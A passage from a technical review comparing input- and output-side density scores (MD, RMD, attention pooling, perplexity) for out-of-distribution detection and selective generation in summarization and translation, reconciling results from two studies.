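This is the earlier sum over uncorrelated directions. Each vector points along one of them and has length 1/√λ, where λ is the variance in that direction. In the two-dimensional example, with variances of 1 and 4, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, ½). The point (0, 4) has projections 0 and 2, the mean projects to 0 on both vectors, and the squared differences sum to 0² + 2² = 4, as before.

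In this formula z is the plain average of the token states, so every token has equal weight in every projection. Hofmann and colleagues instead use each vector as a query, as in an attention layer. The query q_j gives each token state h_s a weight, and the weights produce an average specific to that query:

a_s = exp(β q_jᵀh_s) / [exp(β q_jᵀh₁) + … + exp(β q_jᵀh_L)]

z_j = a₁h₁ + … + a_L h_L

The number β is called the inverse temperature. At zero, all tokens have the same weight. As it grows, the weight concentrates on the token that best matches the query. Pooling all the tokens of all the training texts with the same query gives a reference point μ_j, and the distance is again a sum of squared differences:

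d² = (q₁ᵀz₁ − q₁ᵀμ₁)² + (q₂ᵀz₂ − q₂ᵀμ₂)² + …

In the earlier toy case, a familiar pair has tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With a query of (1, 1) and β = 1, their products with the query are 2 and −2, and their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the pooled projection is 0.982 × 2 − 0.018 × 2 = 1.93. Pooling all the training tokens gives the same value because half of them lie at each point, so the familiar pair's distance is zero. An unfamiliar pair has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both products are 0, so the pooled projection is 0 and the distance is 1.93², or about 3.7. With β = 0, both pairs would have a pooled projection of 0, and their distances would not differ.

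Hofmann and colleagues ran their own version of this test, in which they trained a single query on familiar pairs and matched tokens by Euclidean distance instead of the dot product. The query settled at one of the two familiar locations and separated the pairs perfectly.

For real models, gradient descent fits the queries to the in-domain texts while the language model stays frozen. Training minimises the average distance of these texts minus the sum of log ‖q_j‖². Without the log term, every query would shrink to zero, making every distance zero. In one dimension with β = 0 and variance λ, the quantity to minimise is q²λ − log q², which is smallest at q² = 1/λ, the weight MD uses.

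The formula reduces to MD when β is zero, there are as many queries as dimensions, and all texts have the same length. The learned version may not reduce to MD even then, because training does not force the queries into MD's directions. In summarization with β at zero, the learned version reached a mean AUROC of 0.841 on the input and 0.847 on the output, compared with 0.884 and 0.860 for MD.

The full method can also group several queries into a "head", where they share one set of weights. Hofmann and colleagues gave it as many parameters as the covariance matrix has, so its advantage over MD does not come from having more parameters. It takes 6.6 milliseconds per batch of 32 articles, compared with 0.5 for MD, but the encoder itself takes 28.

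### Does averaging hide the shift in practice?

Attention pooling helps a great deal in summarization. On CNN/DailyMail, compared with MD, it raises the input score's AUROC from 0.690 to 0.975 and the output score's from 0.627 to 0.935. The share of CNN/DailyMail articles that pass the input score's 95% cut-off falls from 92% to 13%.

Over the four summarization sets, attention pooling raises the mean AUROC by 0.105 for the input and 0.104 for the output, so the input's lead barely changes. The results don't show that averaging does more damage on the input side, even though an article has far more tokens than its summary. In translation, attention pooling helps the output a little more, by 0.059 against 0.039 for the input.

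The toy case also doesn't seem to describe what goes wrong on CNN/DailyMail. The binary logit uses the plain average of the encoder states and reaches an AUROC of 0.995 there, higher than attention pooling without background texts. So averaging preserves the information, and plain MD fails because it gives too little weight to the directions that carry it. A learned query can change both these weights and the token weights, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

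Hofmann and colleagues looked at which tokens received weight in four generated summaries and could not trace the unfamiliarity to any single token or small group of tokens. This also suggests that a few odd tokens hidden by the average are not the main problem.

### Temperature can decide which side leads

The value of β matters more than the method's overall results suggest. Each table cell gives the input's AUROC first and the output's second.

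| β | Mean of four summarization sets | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 / 0.847 | 0.668 / 0.777 |
| 0.03 | 0.948 / 0.811 | 0.891 / 0.547 |
| 0.25 | 0.990 / 0.941 | 0.978 / 0.914 |
| 0.5 | 0.987 / 0.956 | 0.961 / 0.934 |
| 1 | 0.974 / 0.951 | 0.914 / 0.931 |
| 2 | 0.953 / 0.952 | 0.843 / 0.933 |

Hofmann and colleagues describe the method as relatively insensitive to β between 0.25 and 2. That is fair for output density, but the AUROC of input density on CNN/DailyMail drops from 0.978 to 0.843 over that range. Input density leads output density by 0.064 at β = 0.25 and trails it by 0.090 at β = 2. This may be because a high β reduces a long article to a few tokens, whereas a one-sentence summary has few tokens to begin with.

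The ranking also depends on how the queries are arranged. With 1,024 queries in a single head, the output scores higher than the input, 0.907 to 0.893, but with two or more heads, the input scores higher every time. Both score highest with 512 heads of two queries, at 0.991 for the input and 0.969 for the output.

The choice of settings therefore matters. For the version without background texts, Hofmann and colleagues picked the settings that best separated in-domain texts from a held-out part of the background corpus. They never trained the queries on background texts, but this selection step still makes the method depend on C4 or ParaCrawl, unlike plain MD. A different selection corpus could lead to a different β, which could change which side is ahead on CNN/DailyMail.

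Hofmann and colleagues also report different mean FPR95 values for summarization in different versions of the paper. Their ICLR 2026 abstract gives 5.91%, while their February 2026 text gives 4.67%. The February text reports 5.91% for β = 0.5, so a change of settings may explain the difference.

### Output MD on CNN/DailyMail: 0.944 or 0.627?

In 2022, the strongest evidence for output scores was plain MD's AUROC of 0.944 on CNN/DailyMail. In the rerun, the AUROC is 0.627, with a standard deviation of 0.0035 across splits, so the drop is too large to be chance. The next table compares the two studies on the four summarization sets they share.

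| Score | Mean AUROC, 2022 | Mean AUROC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Output MD | 0.962 | 0.860 |
| Input RMD | 0.939 | 0.933 |
| Output RMD | 0.979 | 0.975 |

Of the four scores, only output MD has changed much, and both RMD scores are within 0.006 of their earlier values. A good explanation therefore has to account for a larger effect on the decoder than on the encoder, and a larger effect on MD than on RMD.

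The first candidate is the text used to fit the in-domain output Gaussian. Ren and colleagues used human-written reference summaries. Hofmann and colleagues seem to have used the model's own summaries, since their algorithm takes only source texts and generates from them to obtain the decoder states. A Gaussian fitted to the model's summaries would include its habits, such as copying, and might not give them unusual scores.

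This would fit a wider pattern. Output MD led input MD in most of the 2022 tests, which used references, but usually trailed it in Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiments, which probably used generated outputs. In the 2026 rerun, output MD trails in summarization, and its average lead on the eight translation sets shrinks from 0.058 to 0.005.

But the RMD results count against this explanation, at least in its simplest form. If both output Gaussians describe generated text, the contrast between human and model writing disappears from the output RMD, yet that score hardly changed. Perhaps the contrast never mattered much for RMD, or the subtraction removes whatever harmed output MD. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple test would fit one Gaussian on references and another on decoded summaries, using the same PEGASUS model, and score the same test articles with both. The public code for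 the 2026 experiments should make that easier.

Sample size is a weaker candidate. A covariance matrix fitted to few examples is noisy, and MD divides by the estimated variances, so it gives too much weight to directions whose variance the sample understates. If all 1,024 true variances were 1, the estimates would range from about 0.46 to 1.74 with 10,000 examples and from about 0.81 to 1.21 with 100,000. The most overweighted direction would get 2.2 times its proper weight with 10,000 examples and 1.2 times with 100,000.

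More data should therefore improve MD, and in the encoder results input MD did rise, from 0.651 to 0.690 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.799 to 0.864 on Newsroom. Sample size also can't explain the changes in translation, because both studies used 100,000 examples there.

The amount of fitting data could have a small effect on RMD in the rerun, because the two Gaussians were fitted to different numbers of texts. If the embeddings are Gaussian, MD on new texts is too large by a factor of about N/(N − d − 2), where N is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. The factor is 1.01 for the 100,000 XSum texts and 1.11 for the 10,000 C4 documents. An article whose true distance from both Gaussians is 1,024 would have an expected RMD of about −107 instead of 0. The error also grows with the distance from the background, so it can change the ranking of articles as well as the cut-off.

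A third possibility is that the fine-tuned models differ. Both studies fine-tuned PEGASUS-large on XSum, but two fine-tuning runs can produce different hidden states. Müller and Hein linked MD's uneven performance across models to variation in the lengths of image feature vectors, and reduced the problem by scaling every vector to the same length. If the 2026 decoder states vary more in length, MD would perform worse, and subtracting the background might cancel much of that effect. This would fit the table, but it is a guess because neither study reports the lengths.

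Perplexity also suggests that the models, their outputs or the test samples differ. It is computed without fitting a Gaussian, yet its AUROC on Newsroom fell from 0.665 to 0.529. On CNN/DailyMail, however, it barely changed (0.424 and 0.417), so a general change in the summaries doesn't obviously explain the drop in output MD there.

The KNN results also conflict on the encoder side. On CNN/DailyMail, KNN's input AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.543, an even larger drop than that of output MD. The choice between references and decoded outputs cannot explain this, because the encoder states depend only on the source. Ren and colleagues scaled the embeddings to equal length and used the 1,000th neighbour. Different settings or a different encoder could explain the drop.

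### Perplexity on IT text: 0.343 or 0.913?

The second conflict is larger. Perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.343 in 2022 to 0.913 in the rerun on IT text, from 0.359 to 0.913 on subtitles, and from 0.363 to 0.731 on medical text.

A reversed sign would turn 0.343 into 0.657, but it cannot explain these numbers because it would also turn the Koran's 0.657 into 0.343, and the new figure for the Koran is 0.718. Fitting texts, sample size and background cannot explain them either, because perplexity uses none of them. The remaining possible explanations are the translation model, the way it generates and the test sentences.

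Ren and colleagues trained for two million steps with the Adafactor optimizer, while Hofmann and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with AdamW at the same batch size. Ren and colleagues generated translations by beam search with ten candidates and a length correction. Hofmann and colleagues do not state their decoding method. A wide beam favors highly probable outputs, so it tends to lower perplexity, perhaps more on some kinds of text than on others.

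Copying might explain how these differences affect the result. IT text is full of program names and commands that a translation leaves unchanged, and copied words can have low perplexity. A model with longer training or a wider beam might copy more confidently, which would make unfamiliar IT sentences look safe. This is also conjecture. Running both decoding methods on both models would show how much the model and the decoding method each contribute.

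The in-domain sentences may also matter, since each study computes all its AUROCs against the same ones. If the 2026 in-domain sentences were easier to translate, perplexity would detect every shifted set better, and its AUROC did rise on all eight. But it rose by only 0.02 on newstest2014 and 0.06 on the Koran, compared with 0.57 on IT text, so most of the change on IT text must have another cause.

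The conflict weakens Hofmann and colleagues' explanation that perplexity works in translation because the source tightly constrains the output. Translation was just as constrained in 2022, when perplexity fell below 0.5 on six of these eight sets. The task itself may help, but the model or the decoding must matter at least as much.

They also write that perplexity outperforms every output-side score except attention pooling. That is true for FPR95, but KNN has a higher mean AUROC than perplexity (0.744 against 0.723). Perplexity beats output MD on both measures. In the 2022 tests, output MD beat perplexity on all eight sets, so the two studies also differ on whether the decoder's hidden states improve on its probabilities.

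## Correlation with human ratings and translation quality

A system that abstains has to identify bad outputs, and the shift-detection results can't show whether either score does that. Of the studies covered so far, only the one by Ren and colleagues compared both scores with output quality. In summarization, the output RMD agreed with human ratings better than the input RMD did, mostly because it also separated better summaries from worse ones within a single dataset. In translation, the input RMD correlated with quality slightly better than the output RMD did, but perplexity beat both.

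### What the raters and BLEURT could judge

Ren and colleagues used a PEGASUS model trained on XSum to summarize 100 texts each from XSum, CNN/DailyMail, Reddit TIFU and SAMSum. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave each summary one overall rating from 1 to 5, based on how informative, faithful and fluent it was. The workers had to be in the United States and have at least 1,000 approved tasks, and they earned $0.80 per rating. Ren and colleagues divided the median of the three ratings by 5, so the lowest possible value is 0.2.

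The raters saw the source text but no reference summary, so they could give a high rating to a good summary in an unusual style. ROUGE-1 can't do this because it counts the words that a summary shares with the reference. The CNN/DailyMail summaries get less than half the ROUGE-1 score of the XSum summaries (0.226 against 0.474), although their human ratings are fairly close (0.62 against 0.70). SAMSum also scores higher than Reddit TIFU on ROUGE-1, while the raters preferred the Reddit summaries.

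A single rating does not show whether a summary was false, uninformative or badly written, and false details are easy to miss. The sample rating form contains a court report about a man who attacked a teenage couple. The summary says that he "has been jailed for two years", but the article on the form does not mention a jail term for the attack. The three raters also disagreed, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points on the five-point scale. This disagreement probably lowers every score's correlation with the ratings.

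Ren and colleagues used BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings, to score translations of 1,000 sentences from each of ten test sets. BLEURT compares a translation with a reference but can recognise a correct paraphrase. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) provides some independent support for BLEURT, as professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in translations selected with it than in ordinary beam-search output.

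However, BLEURT depends on the reference translation, which can be wrong. In the same 2021 study, the human translation of the German-English test set contained critical errors and ranked below every machine translation. Comparisons between domains are also uncertain. A legal phrase often has one standard translation, while a verse of the Koran can have many good ones, so an equally good translation of the verse may score lower.

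### Correlation with the ratings of summaries

The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the human ratings. Ren and colleagues reverse the sign of every score except the NLI model's, which should rise with quality. The last column pools all 400 summaries.

| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.044 | −0.018 | −0.017 | 0.133 | 0.328 |
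| Output MD | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Input binary logit | −0.022 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.233 |
| Output binary logit | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| NLI model | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

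If a score has no relation to quality and there are no ties, the variance of tau for n summaries is:

Var(τ) = 2(2n + 5) / [9n(n − 1)]

This gives a standard error of about 0.07 for 100 summaries and 0.03 for 400. Output RMD's pooled tau is 0.049 higher than input RMD's, which is only about 1.5 times the standard error of a single pooled tau. The difference is also small in practice. Ignoring ties, output RMD orders about 69 of every 100 pairs the same way the raters do, compared with 67 for input RMD and 65 for perplexity.

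The results within each dataset favour the output score more clearly. The correlation for input RMD is close to zero on three of the four datasets and reaches 0.133 on SAMSum, about twice the standard error. Output RMD is not useful on XSum, but its correlation on the three shifted datasets is 2.6 to 4.6 standard errors above zero. Over the four datasets, the correlation averages 0.19 for output RMD and 0.03 for input RMD. This difference is about three times its standard error, even if the errors in the two averages are independent.

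On Reddit TIFU and SAMSum, output MD does about as well as output RMD, so the output score's advantage there does not depend on the background correction. It does depend on the correction on CNN/DailyMail, where output MD has a tau of −0.055 and output RMD has a tau of 0.177. The results on the two far datasets fit Ren and colleagues' suggestion that bad summaries look unlike reference summaries, and they are better evidence for it than the AUROCs. A high AUROC only shows that summaries of chat dialogues differ from summaries of news, whereas these correlations show that worse summaries tend to be more unusual among the chat dialogues themselves.

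### How much comes from knowing the dataset

A score can have a good pooled tau without distinguishing between any two summaries from the same dataset. The raters liked the BBC summaries much better on average, so the score only has to rank the BBC articles as more familiar than the chat dialogues.

The 400 summaries form 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs. Each dataset has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of its own, so 19,800 pairs, or about 25%, lie within a dataset. The other 60,000 combine summaries from two datasets. Without ties, the pooled tau would be a weighted average:

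τ_pooled = 0.25 × τ_within + 0.75 × τ_between

Ren and colleagues do not report τ_between, but the other figures give an approximate value. It is not exact because the ratings have only five levels, so many pairs tie. Ties are probably more common within a dataset than between two, so the true weights differ somewhat from 0.25 and 0.75.

| Score | Average within datasets | Between datasets (estimate) | Pooled |
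|---|---|---|---|
| Input RMD | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.300 |
| Output binary logit | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.213 |

Pairs of summaries from the same dataset contribute about 0.047 to the pooled tau of output RMD and 0.008 to that of input RMD. This difference accounts for roughly 0.04 of the 0.05 gap between the two pooled taus. The two scores rank summaries from different datasets almost equally well, and nearly all of input RMD's pooled correlation comes from these cross-dataset pairs.

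The pooled figures therefore depend heavily on Ren and colleagues' mix, in which only a quarter of the texts come from the training domain. Suppose a summarizer receives 900 BBC articles and 100 chat dialogues. About 81% of all pairs are then two BBC articles, and 18% are an article and a dialogue. Even if input RMD ranked every mixed pair correctly, its pooled tau would be only about 0.19, given its results within XSum and SAMSum. Perplexity would be the better predictor with mostly familiar input, since its tau would reach about 0.21 even if it ranked the mixed pairs no better than chance.

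### When the better shift detector predicts quality worse

The output binary logit detects shift better than output RMD on both news datasets and about as well on the far datasets, but its pooled correlation with the ratings is lower, at 0.213 compared with 0.385. Similarly, the input binary logit almost perfectly separates CNN/DailyMail articles from XSum, but has a tau of −0.061 with the CNN/DailyMail ratings.

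Part of the reason is that AUROC covers only the comparisons between XSum and the shifted datasets, which make up 30,000 of the 60,000 mixed pairs. The other 30,000 combine two shifted datasets. A score that recognised BBC articles perfectly but gave all other texts similar values would help with the first group but not the second. The second group includes pairs that match a CNN/DailyMail summary with one from Reddit TIFU or SAMSum, which the raters liked much less. The binary logit mostly fails to separate near from far shift, while RMD places the shifted news datasets between XSum and the non-news datasets.

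A strong separation from XSum can even be a disadvantage. CNN/DailyMail summaries are only slightly worse than XSum summaries on average, so in many pairs with one summary from each dataset, the CNN/DailyMail summary is better. A score that ranks nearly every CNN/DailyMail article as less familiar gets nearly all of those pairs wrong.

### Correlation with translation quality

The table lists the translation test sets from highest to lowest average BLEURT. With 1,000 sentences, a tau has a standard error of about 0.02.

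| Test set | Average BLEURT | Input RMD | Output RMD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.78 | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.389 |
| newstest2014 | 0.73 | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.337 |
| Held-out part of training domain | 0.67 | 0.147 | 0.086 | 0.309 |
| newsdiscusstest2015 | 0.67 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.375 |
| newsdiscussdev2015 | 0.66 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.352 |
| Medical | 0.64 | 0.013 | −0.026 | 0.224 |
| IT | 0.59 | −0.060 | −0.056 | 0.225 |
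| MTNT | 0.57 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.341 |
| Subtitles | 0.55 | 0.098 | 0.061 | 0.227 |
| Koran | 0.49 | −0.071 | −0.077 | 0.222 |
| Pooled | – | 0.195 | 0.170 | 0.286 |

Input RMD has a higher correlation with translation quality than output RMD on nine of the ten sets, but the difference is never more than 0.062. Both correlations are close to zero on medical text and slightly negative on IT text and the Koran, where more familiar sentences tend to have slightly worse translations. Perplexity correlates much more strongly with quality than either RMD score on every set.

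The ten test sets are equal in size, so only 10% of the pooled sentence pairs lie within one set. By the same approximate split, almost all of input RMD's pooled lead of 0.025 comes from pairs that span different sets. In summarization, by contrast, the output score's lead came mainly from pairs within the same dataset.

RMD indicates translation quality mostly at the level of whole domains. Ranking the ten sets by their AUROC under input RMD, with the held-out part at 0.5, gives a tau of 0.73 with average BLEURT. The same calculation for perplexity gives −0.02, so perplexity is essentially no help in identifying which domains the model translates badly. Perplexity nevertheless does better on pairs from different sets, with an estimated tau of 0.28 compared with 0.21 for input RMD. Quality must vary so much between sentences that knowing the domain helps less than knowing something about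 the individual translation.

Plain MD does worse still, with a pooled tau of 0.007 for the input and 0.083 for the output. Both versions have negative correlations on eight of the ten sets. On law, the tau for input MD is −0.171, so a system that withheld the sentences with the highest distance would tend to discard the better translations. Sentence length may be responsible. An average over four tokens varies much more than an average over forty, so short sentences should often lie far from the mean, and many of them are easy to translate. The background also contains short sentences, which would explain why RMD mostly removes the problem. Computing the correlations separately for short and long sentences would test this.

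### The law texts

The law set shows that a domain label can be misleading. Ren and colleagues count it as shifted, but by both RMD scores, it looks more familiar than the held-out part of the training domain, with AUROCs below 0.4. With C4 sentences as the background, both AUROCs fall below 0.27.

The wording of the texts supports the scores rather than the label. Law shares more of its single words with the training data than the held-out part does. For longer phrases, it ranks just behind the held-out part and well ahead of every other set. Of its distinct four-word sequences, 1.1% also occur in a sample of the training data, compared with 1.3% for the held-out part and at most 0.5% for the others.

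The law set also has the best translations, as measured by both BLEU and BLEURT. Both measures compare the translation with a reference, so standard legal phrasing may inflate the scores, but the lead over the held-out part is large (53.8 against 41.8 on BLEU).

An AUROC below 0.4 is a failure for shift detection, but the same ranking is right for abstention, because a system that withheld the least familiar sentences first would keep most of the law translations. A detector that separated law perfectly from the training domain would score higher on the benchmark but discard the model's best translations. Law was again hard to detect in the 2026 rerun by Hofmann and colleagues, where the best method without background texts reached an AUROC of only 0.65.

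### Perplexity weakens as shift grows

In summarization, perplexity's correlation with the ratings falls from 0.256 on XSum to 0.186 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.081 on Reddit TIFU and 0.068 on SAMSum. The last two are barely more than one standard error above zero. The drop from XSum to SAMSum is about twice its standard error, so it could be partly chance. When Ren and colleagues grouped the summaries by output RMD instead of by dataset, perplexity's correlation with quality again fell as the texts became less familiar.

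Output RMD changes in the opposite direction, from 0.053 on XSum to 0.314 on SAMSum. Perplexity is more useful on familiar texts and output RMD on unfamiliar ones, so Ren and colleagues combined them.

An alternative explanation is that the ratings vary less on the far datasets. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found much lower correlations with human judgements for language pairs with plenty of training data, mainly because the quality of those translations varied little. SAMSum's average rating is about 1.9 out of 5, so many of its summaries probably share the lowest ratings. But output RMD does best on SAMSum, so the ratings there must vary enough for a score to predict them.

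The decline is less regular in translation than in summarization. Perplexity's tau is 0.309 on the held-out part and about 0.22 on medical text, IT text, subtitles and the Koran. It is above 0.309 on law, MTNT and the three news sets, although Ren and colleagues name only MTNT as an exception to the decline. Perplexity remains useful on all ten translation sets, whereas in summarization it is nearly useless on far-shift data.

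Darrin and Piantanida found a similar weakening with other translation models, on shifts that included new domains and closely related languages. The correlation between likelihood, which carries the same information as perplexity, and BLEU fell from 0.28 on in-domain text to 0.06 on shifted text. The correlation with COMET fell from 0.44 to 0.23, and the correlation with BERTScore, which compares a translation with its reference through word embeddings, fell from 0.25 to −0.23. One likely cause is copying, which can keep perplexity low. Given the Catalan "Bon any nou!" ("Happy New Year!"), their Spanish-English model returned it unchanged.

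### Evidence from one side only

A non-exhaustive search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that correlate both scores with output quality. Hofmann and colleagues scored both inputs and outputs in 2026, but their main results cover only shift detection. The direct comparison therefore relies on 400 rated summaries from one model and BLEURT scores for one translation model.

Darrin and Piantanida's results also suggest that input-side distance is a weak predictor of translation quality. When they computed MD from encoder states alone, its correlations with BLEU and COMET were at most 0.09 in absolute value, both on the pooled data and on in-domain and shifted text separately. The largest correlation with BERTScore was 0.29.

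Despite these weak results, the encoder states do contain information about quality, which a distance to the training data may miss. In *Who Needs Decoders?*, Fathullah, Radmard and colleagues (2023) trained small models to predict the BERTScore of translations and the word error rate of speech transcripts from the encoder states, without generating the output. For tasks such as filtering data, these predictions were better than uncertainty estimates from the main model's probabilities. Unlike the input RMD, however, such predictors need training examples with known quality.

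Research on output density has moved to decoder-only models. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) defines MD and RMD for either encoder or decoder states. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2025) cites that benchmark as evidence that distances based on an output's average embedding do substantially worse than trivial baselines at selective generation.

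The paper's own method instead computes a distance for each generated token and averages the distances. It fits the Gaussian only to tokens from answers that passed a quality check, so the Gaussian describes good outputs rather than typical ones. A supervised version learns from rated answers how to combine the distances from different layers. The paper reports substantial improvements over existing methods on eleven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It does not compute a matching score for the prompt, so the results can't show whether scoring the output works better than scoring the prompt.

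## Abstention experiments

A correlation with quality counts every pair of outputs equally, but a developer who wants a system to abstain needs to know how good the remaining outputs are after the system withholds a given share. Ren and colleagues simulated abstention with the summaries and translations from their correlation tests. Output density helped more than input density for summaries, but the choice hardly mattered for translations.

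### The quality-abstention curve

In selective generation, a system shows an output only if its predicted quality is high enough. To simulate this, Ren and colleagues rank all test outputs by a score, remove the fraction α with the worst scores, and average the quality of the rest. The quality-abstention curve plots this average against α.

Suppose a model writes ten summaries. From the most to the least unfamiliar by some density score, their qualities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8. The system withholds them in that order:

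| Summaries withheld | Quality of the latest one withheld | Average quality of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The curve dips at the fourth step because the system discards a good summary, and again at the end, when it discards the best one.

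The area under the curve, computed with ten steps of width 0.1, summarizes it as a single number, here 0.73. Withholding summaries at random would leave the average at 0.58 at every rate, so the area would also be 0.58. A perfect ranking, which always removes the worst remaining summary, would give an area of 0.78.

These two reference points matter because an area means little without them. Malinin and Gales build them into the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which divides the gain over random by the largest possible gain:

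PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for a perfect ranking − area for random)

In the example, the ratio is 0.15/0.20, or about 0.77. A ratio of 0 means the score does no better than chance, and a negative ratio means it tends to discard the better outputs. Ren and colleagues report plain areas instead of this ratio.

### Two ways to add density to perplexity

Ren and colleagues combined perplexity with density in two ways. The simpler one adds percentile ranks. If R(x) is the position of case x in a list of N cases sorted from low to high, then:

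PR(x) = 100 × R(x) / N

PR_sum(x) = PR_perplexity(x) + PR_density(x)

Converting the two scores to ranks puts them on the same scale and requires no quality labels. But a low rank on one score can cancel a high rank on the other. Suppose one of 400 summaries copies its article and ranks 40th by perplexity and 360th by output RMD. Its percentile ranks add up to 10 + 90 = 100, the same as for a summary in the middle of both lists. A live system also receives cases one at a time, so it would have to rank each one against a stored sample.

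Their other method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. They trained it on a random 10% of the data, with ROUGE-1 as the quality label for summaries and BLEURT for translations. Both metrics require reference outputs. That sample seems to come from the same mixture of datasets as the test cases, so the regression learns its weights from Reddit posts and chat dialogues that already have human-written summaries.

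Developers rarely have such labels for the text users will send, and a regression fitted only to BBC articles could not learn how quality falls on other text. ROUGE-1 scores are also higher for summaries in XSum's style, so the regression may partly learn to identify which dataset a case comes from. The percentile-rank sum is therefore the more realistic test of abstention under an unexpected shift.

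### Areas under the curves

In this table, a plus sign means a sum of percentile ranks. Higher is better.

| Score | Summaries, human ratings | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Translations, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.464 | 0.208 | 0.583 |
| Output MD | 0.469 | 0.219 | 0.601 |
| Input RMD | 0.466 | 0.214 | 0.623 |
| Output RMD | 0.474 | 0.221 | 0.618 |
| Input binary logit | 0.445 | 0.217 | 0.621 |
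| Output binary logit | 0.441 | 0.207 | 0.608 |
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.221 | 0.627 |
| Perplexity + input RMD | 0.468 | 0.222 | 0.647 |
| Perplexity + output RMD | 0.478 | 0.228 | 0.646 |
| Perplexity + both RMD scores | 0.476 | 0.224 | 0.641 |
| Linear regression | 0.481 | 0.229 | 0.645 |

The areas in the ratings column seem too low at first. The 400 rated summaries have an average quality of about 0.54, so random abstention over the full range would give an area of about 0.54. Every area in the column is lower, even though every score there has a positive pooled correlation with the ratings. Translation has the same problem, with an average BLEURT of 0.64 and an area of 0.627 for perplexity.

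The areas must therefore cover only part of the range from 0 to 100% abstention, but Ren and colleagues do not state which part. In the ten-summary example, stopping after the first five steps would give an area of 0.33, even though the average quality over those steps is 0.65. Areas within a column should still be comparable, but comparisons between columns and percentage gains are unreliable.

The gaps are small. If the summary curves stopped at 80% abstention, output RMD's lead of 0.008 over input RMD would be a difference of 0.01 in average quality, or 0.05 points on the raters' five-point scale. There are no error margins for the areas. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of 200 summaries would have a standard error of about 0.018. The error in the difference between two curves would be smaller, since they share many summaries, but a lead of 0.01 could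 still be due to chance.

The output score has a larger area than the input score with both MD and RMD, whether quality is measured by human ratings or ROUGE-1. It also has the larger area when each score is combined with perplexity (0.478 against 0.468). Output RMD alone has a larger area than perplexity and input RMD combined. With binary logits, the input score has the larger area. Both logits are excellent shift detectors, but they do worse than perplexity by human ratings.

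For translation, input RMD scores 0.005 higher than output RMD, and the gap shrinks to 0.001 when each is combined with perplexity. Both combinations score about 0.02 higher than perplexity alone and slightly higher than the external tool COMET, which scores 0.644. A developer who already uses perplexity would gain from adding a density score, but these results give almost no reason to prefer input density over output density, or the reverse.

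### Why adding both sides does not help

In the percentile-rank sum, perplexity plus both the input and output RMD scores does worse than perplexity plus the better one in all three columns. The same is true with binary logits, where the areas for human ratings are 0.456 with both scores and 0.461 with either one. This suggests that the two scores carry similar information about quality, since using both should help if they carried different information.

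One explanation is redundancy, meaning that the two density scores rank cases in much the same way. Another is that the sum gives density two votes and perplexity one. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose all three scores have the same variance, and their correlations with quality are p for perplexity, i for the input score and o for the output score. Let ρ be the correlation between the two density scores, and assume that neither is correlated with perplexity. The correlation of each sum with quality is then:

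perplexity + output: (p + o) / √2

perplexity + input + output: (p + i + o) / √(3 + 2ρ)

If all three scores predict quality equally well, adding the third hurts only when ρ is above 0.75. When ρ is lower, the information the third score adds outweighs the effect of giving perplexity a smaller share of the combined score.

Only the relative sizes of p, i and o matter, so the pooled tau values can be used in their place. With these values, the break-even ρ is about 0.72 for summaries. It is about 0.33 for translations, where perplexity is the strongest predictor and the input score replaces the output score in the shorter sum. The result for summaries therefore suggests that input and output RMD are strongly correlated, while a moderate correlation would be enough to explain the result for translations. This estimate is rough because perplexity and density are probably correlated too, and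 because an area is a different measure from a correlation.

The regression also suggests that the input and output density scores are redundant. It can weight each score separately, so counting density twice should not hurt its performance. Yet it beats perplexity plus output RMD by only 0.003 on the human ratings, and in translation it scores 0.002 below perplexity plus input RMD.

This redundancy may depend on the test mixture. Both RMD scores separate news from chat dialogues, and half of the rated summaries are of texts other than news. Within a single dataset, the output score tracked the ratings much better than the input score, so the two scores must differ more within a dataset than across the mixture.

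### Which outputs the system withholds

Ren and colleagues also counted how many cases from each dataset remained as abstention increased. For summarization, they ranked cases by perplexity plus output RMD. The system first withheld summaries of Reddit posts and chat dialogues. It kept all the CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total, and it kept XSum summaries the longest.

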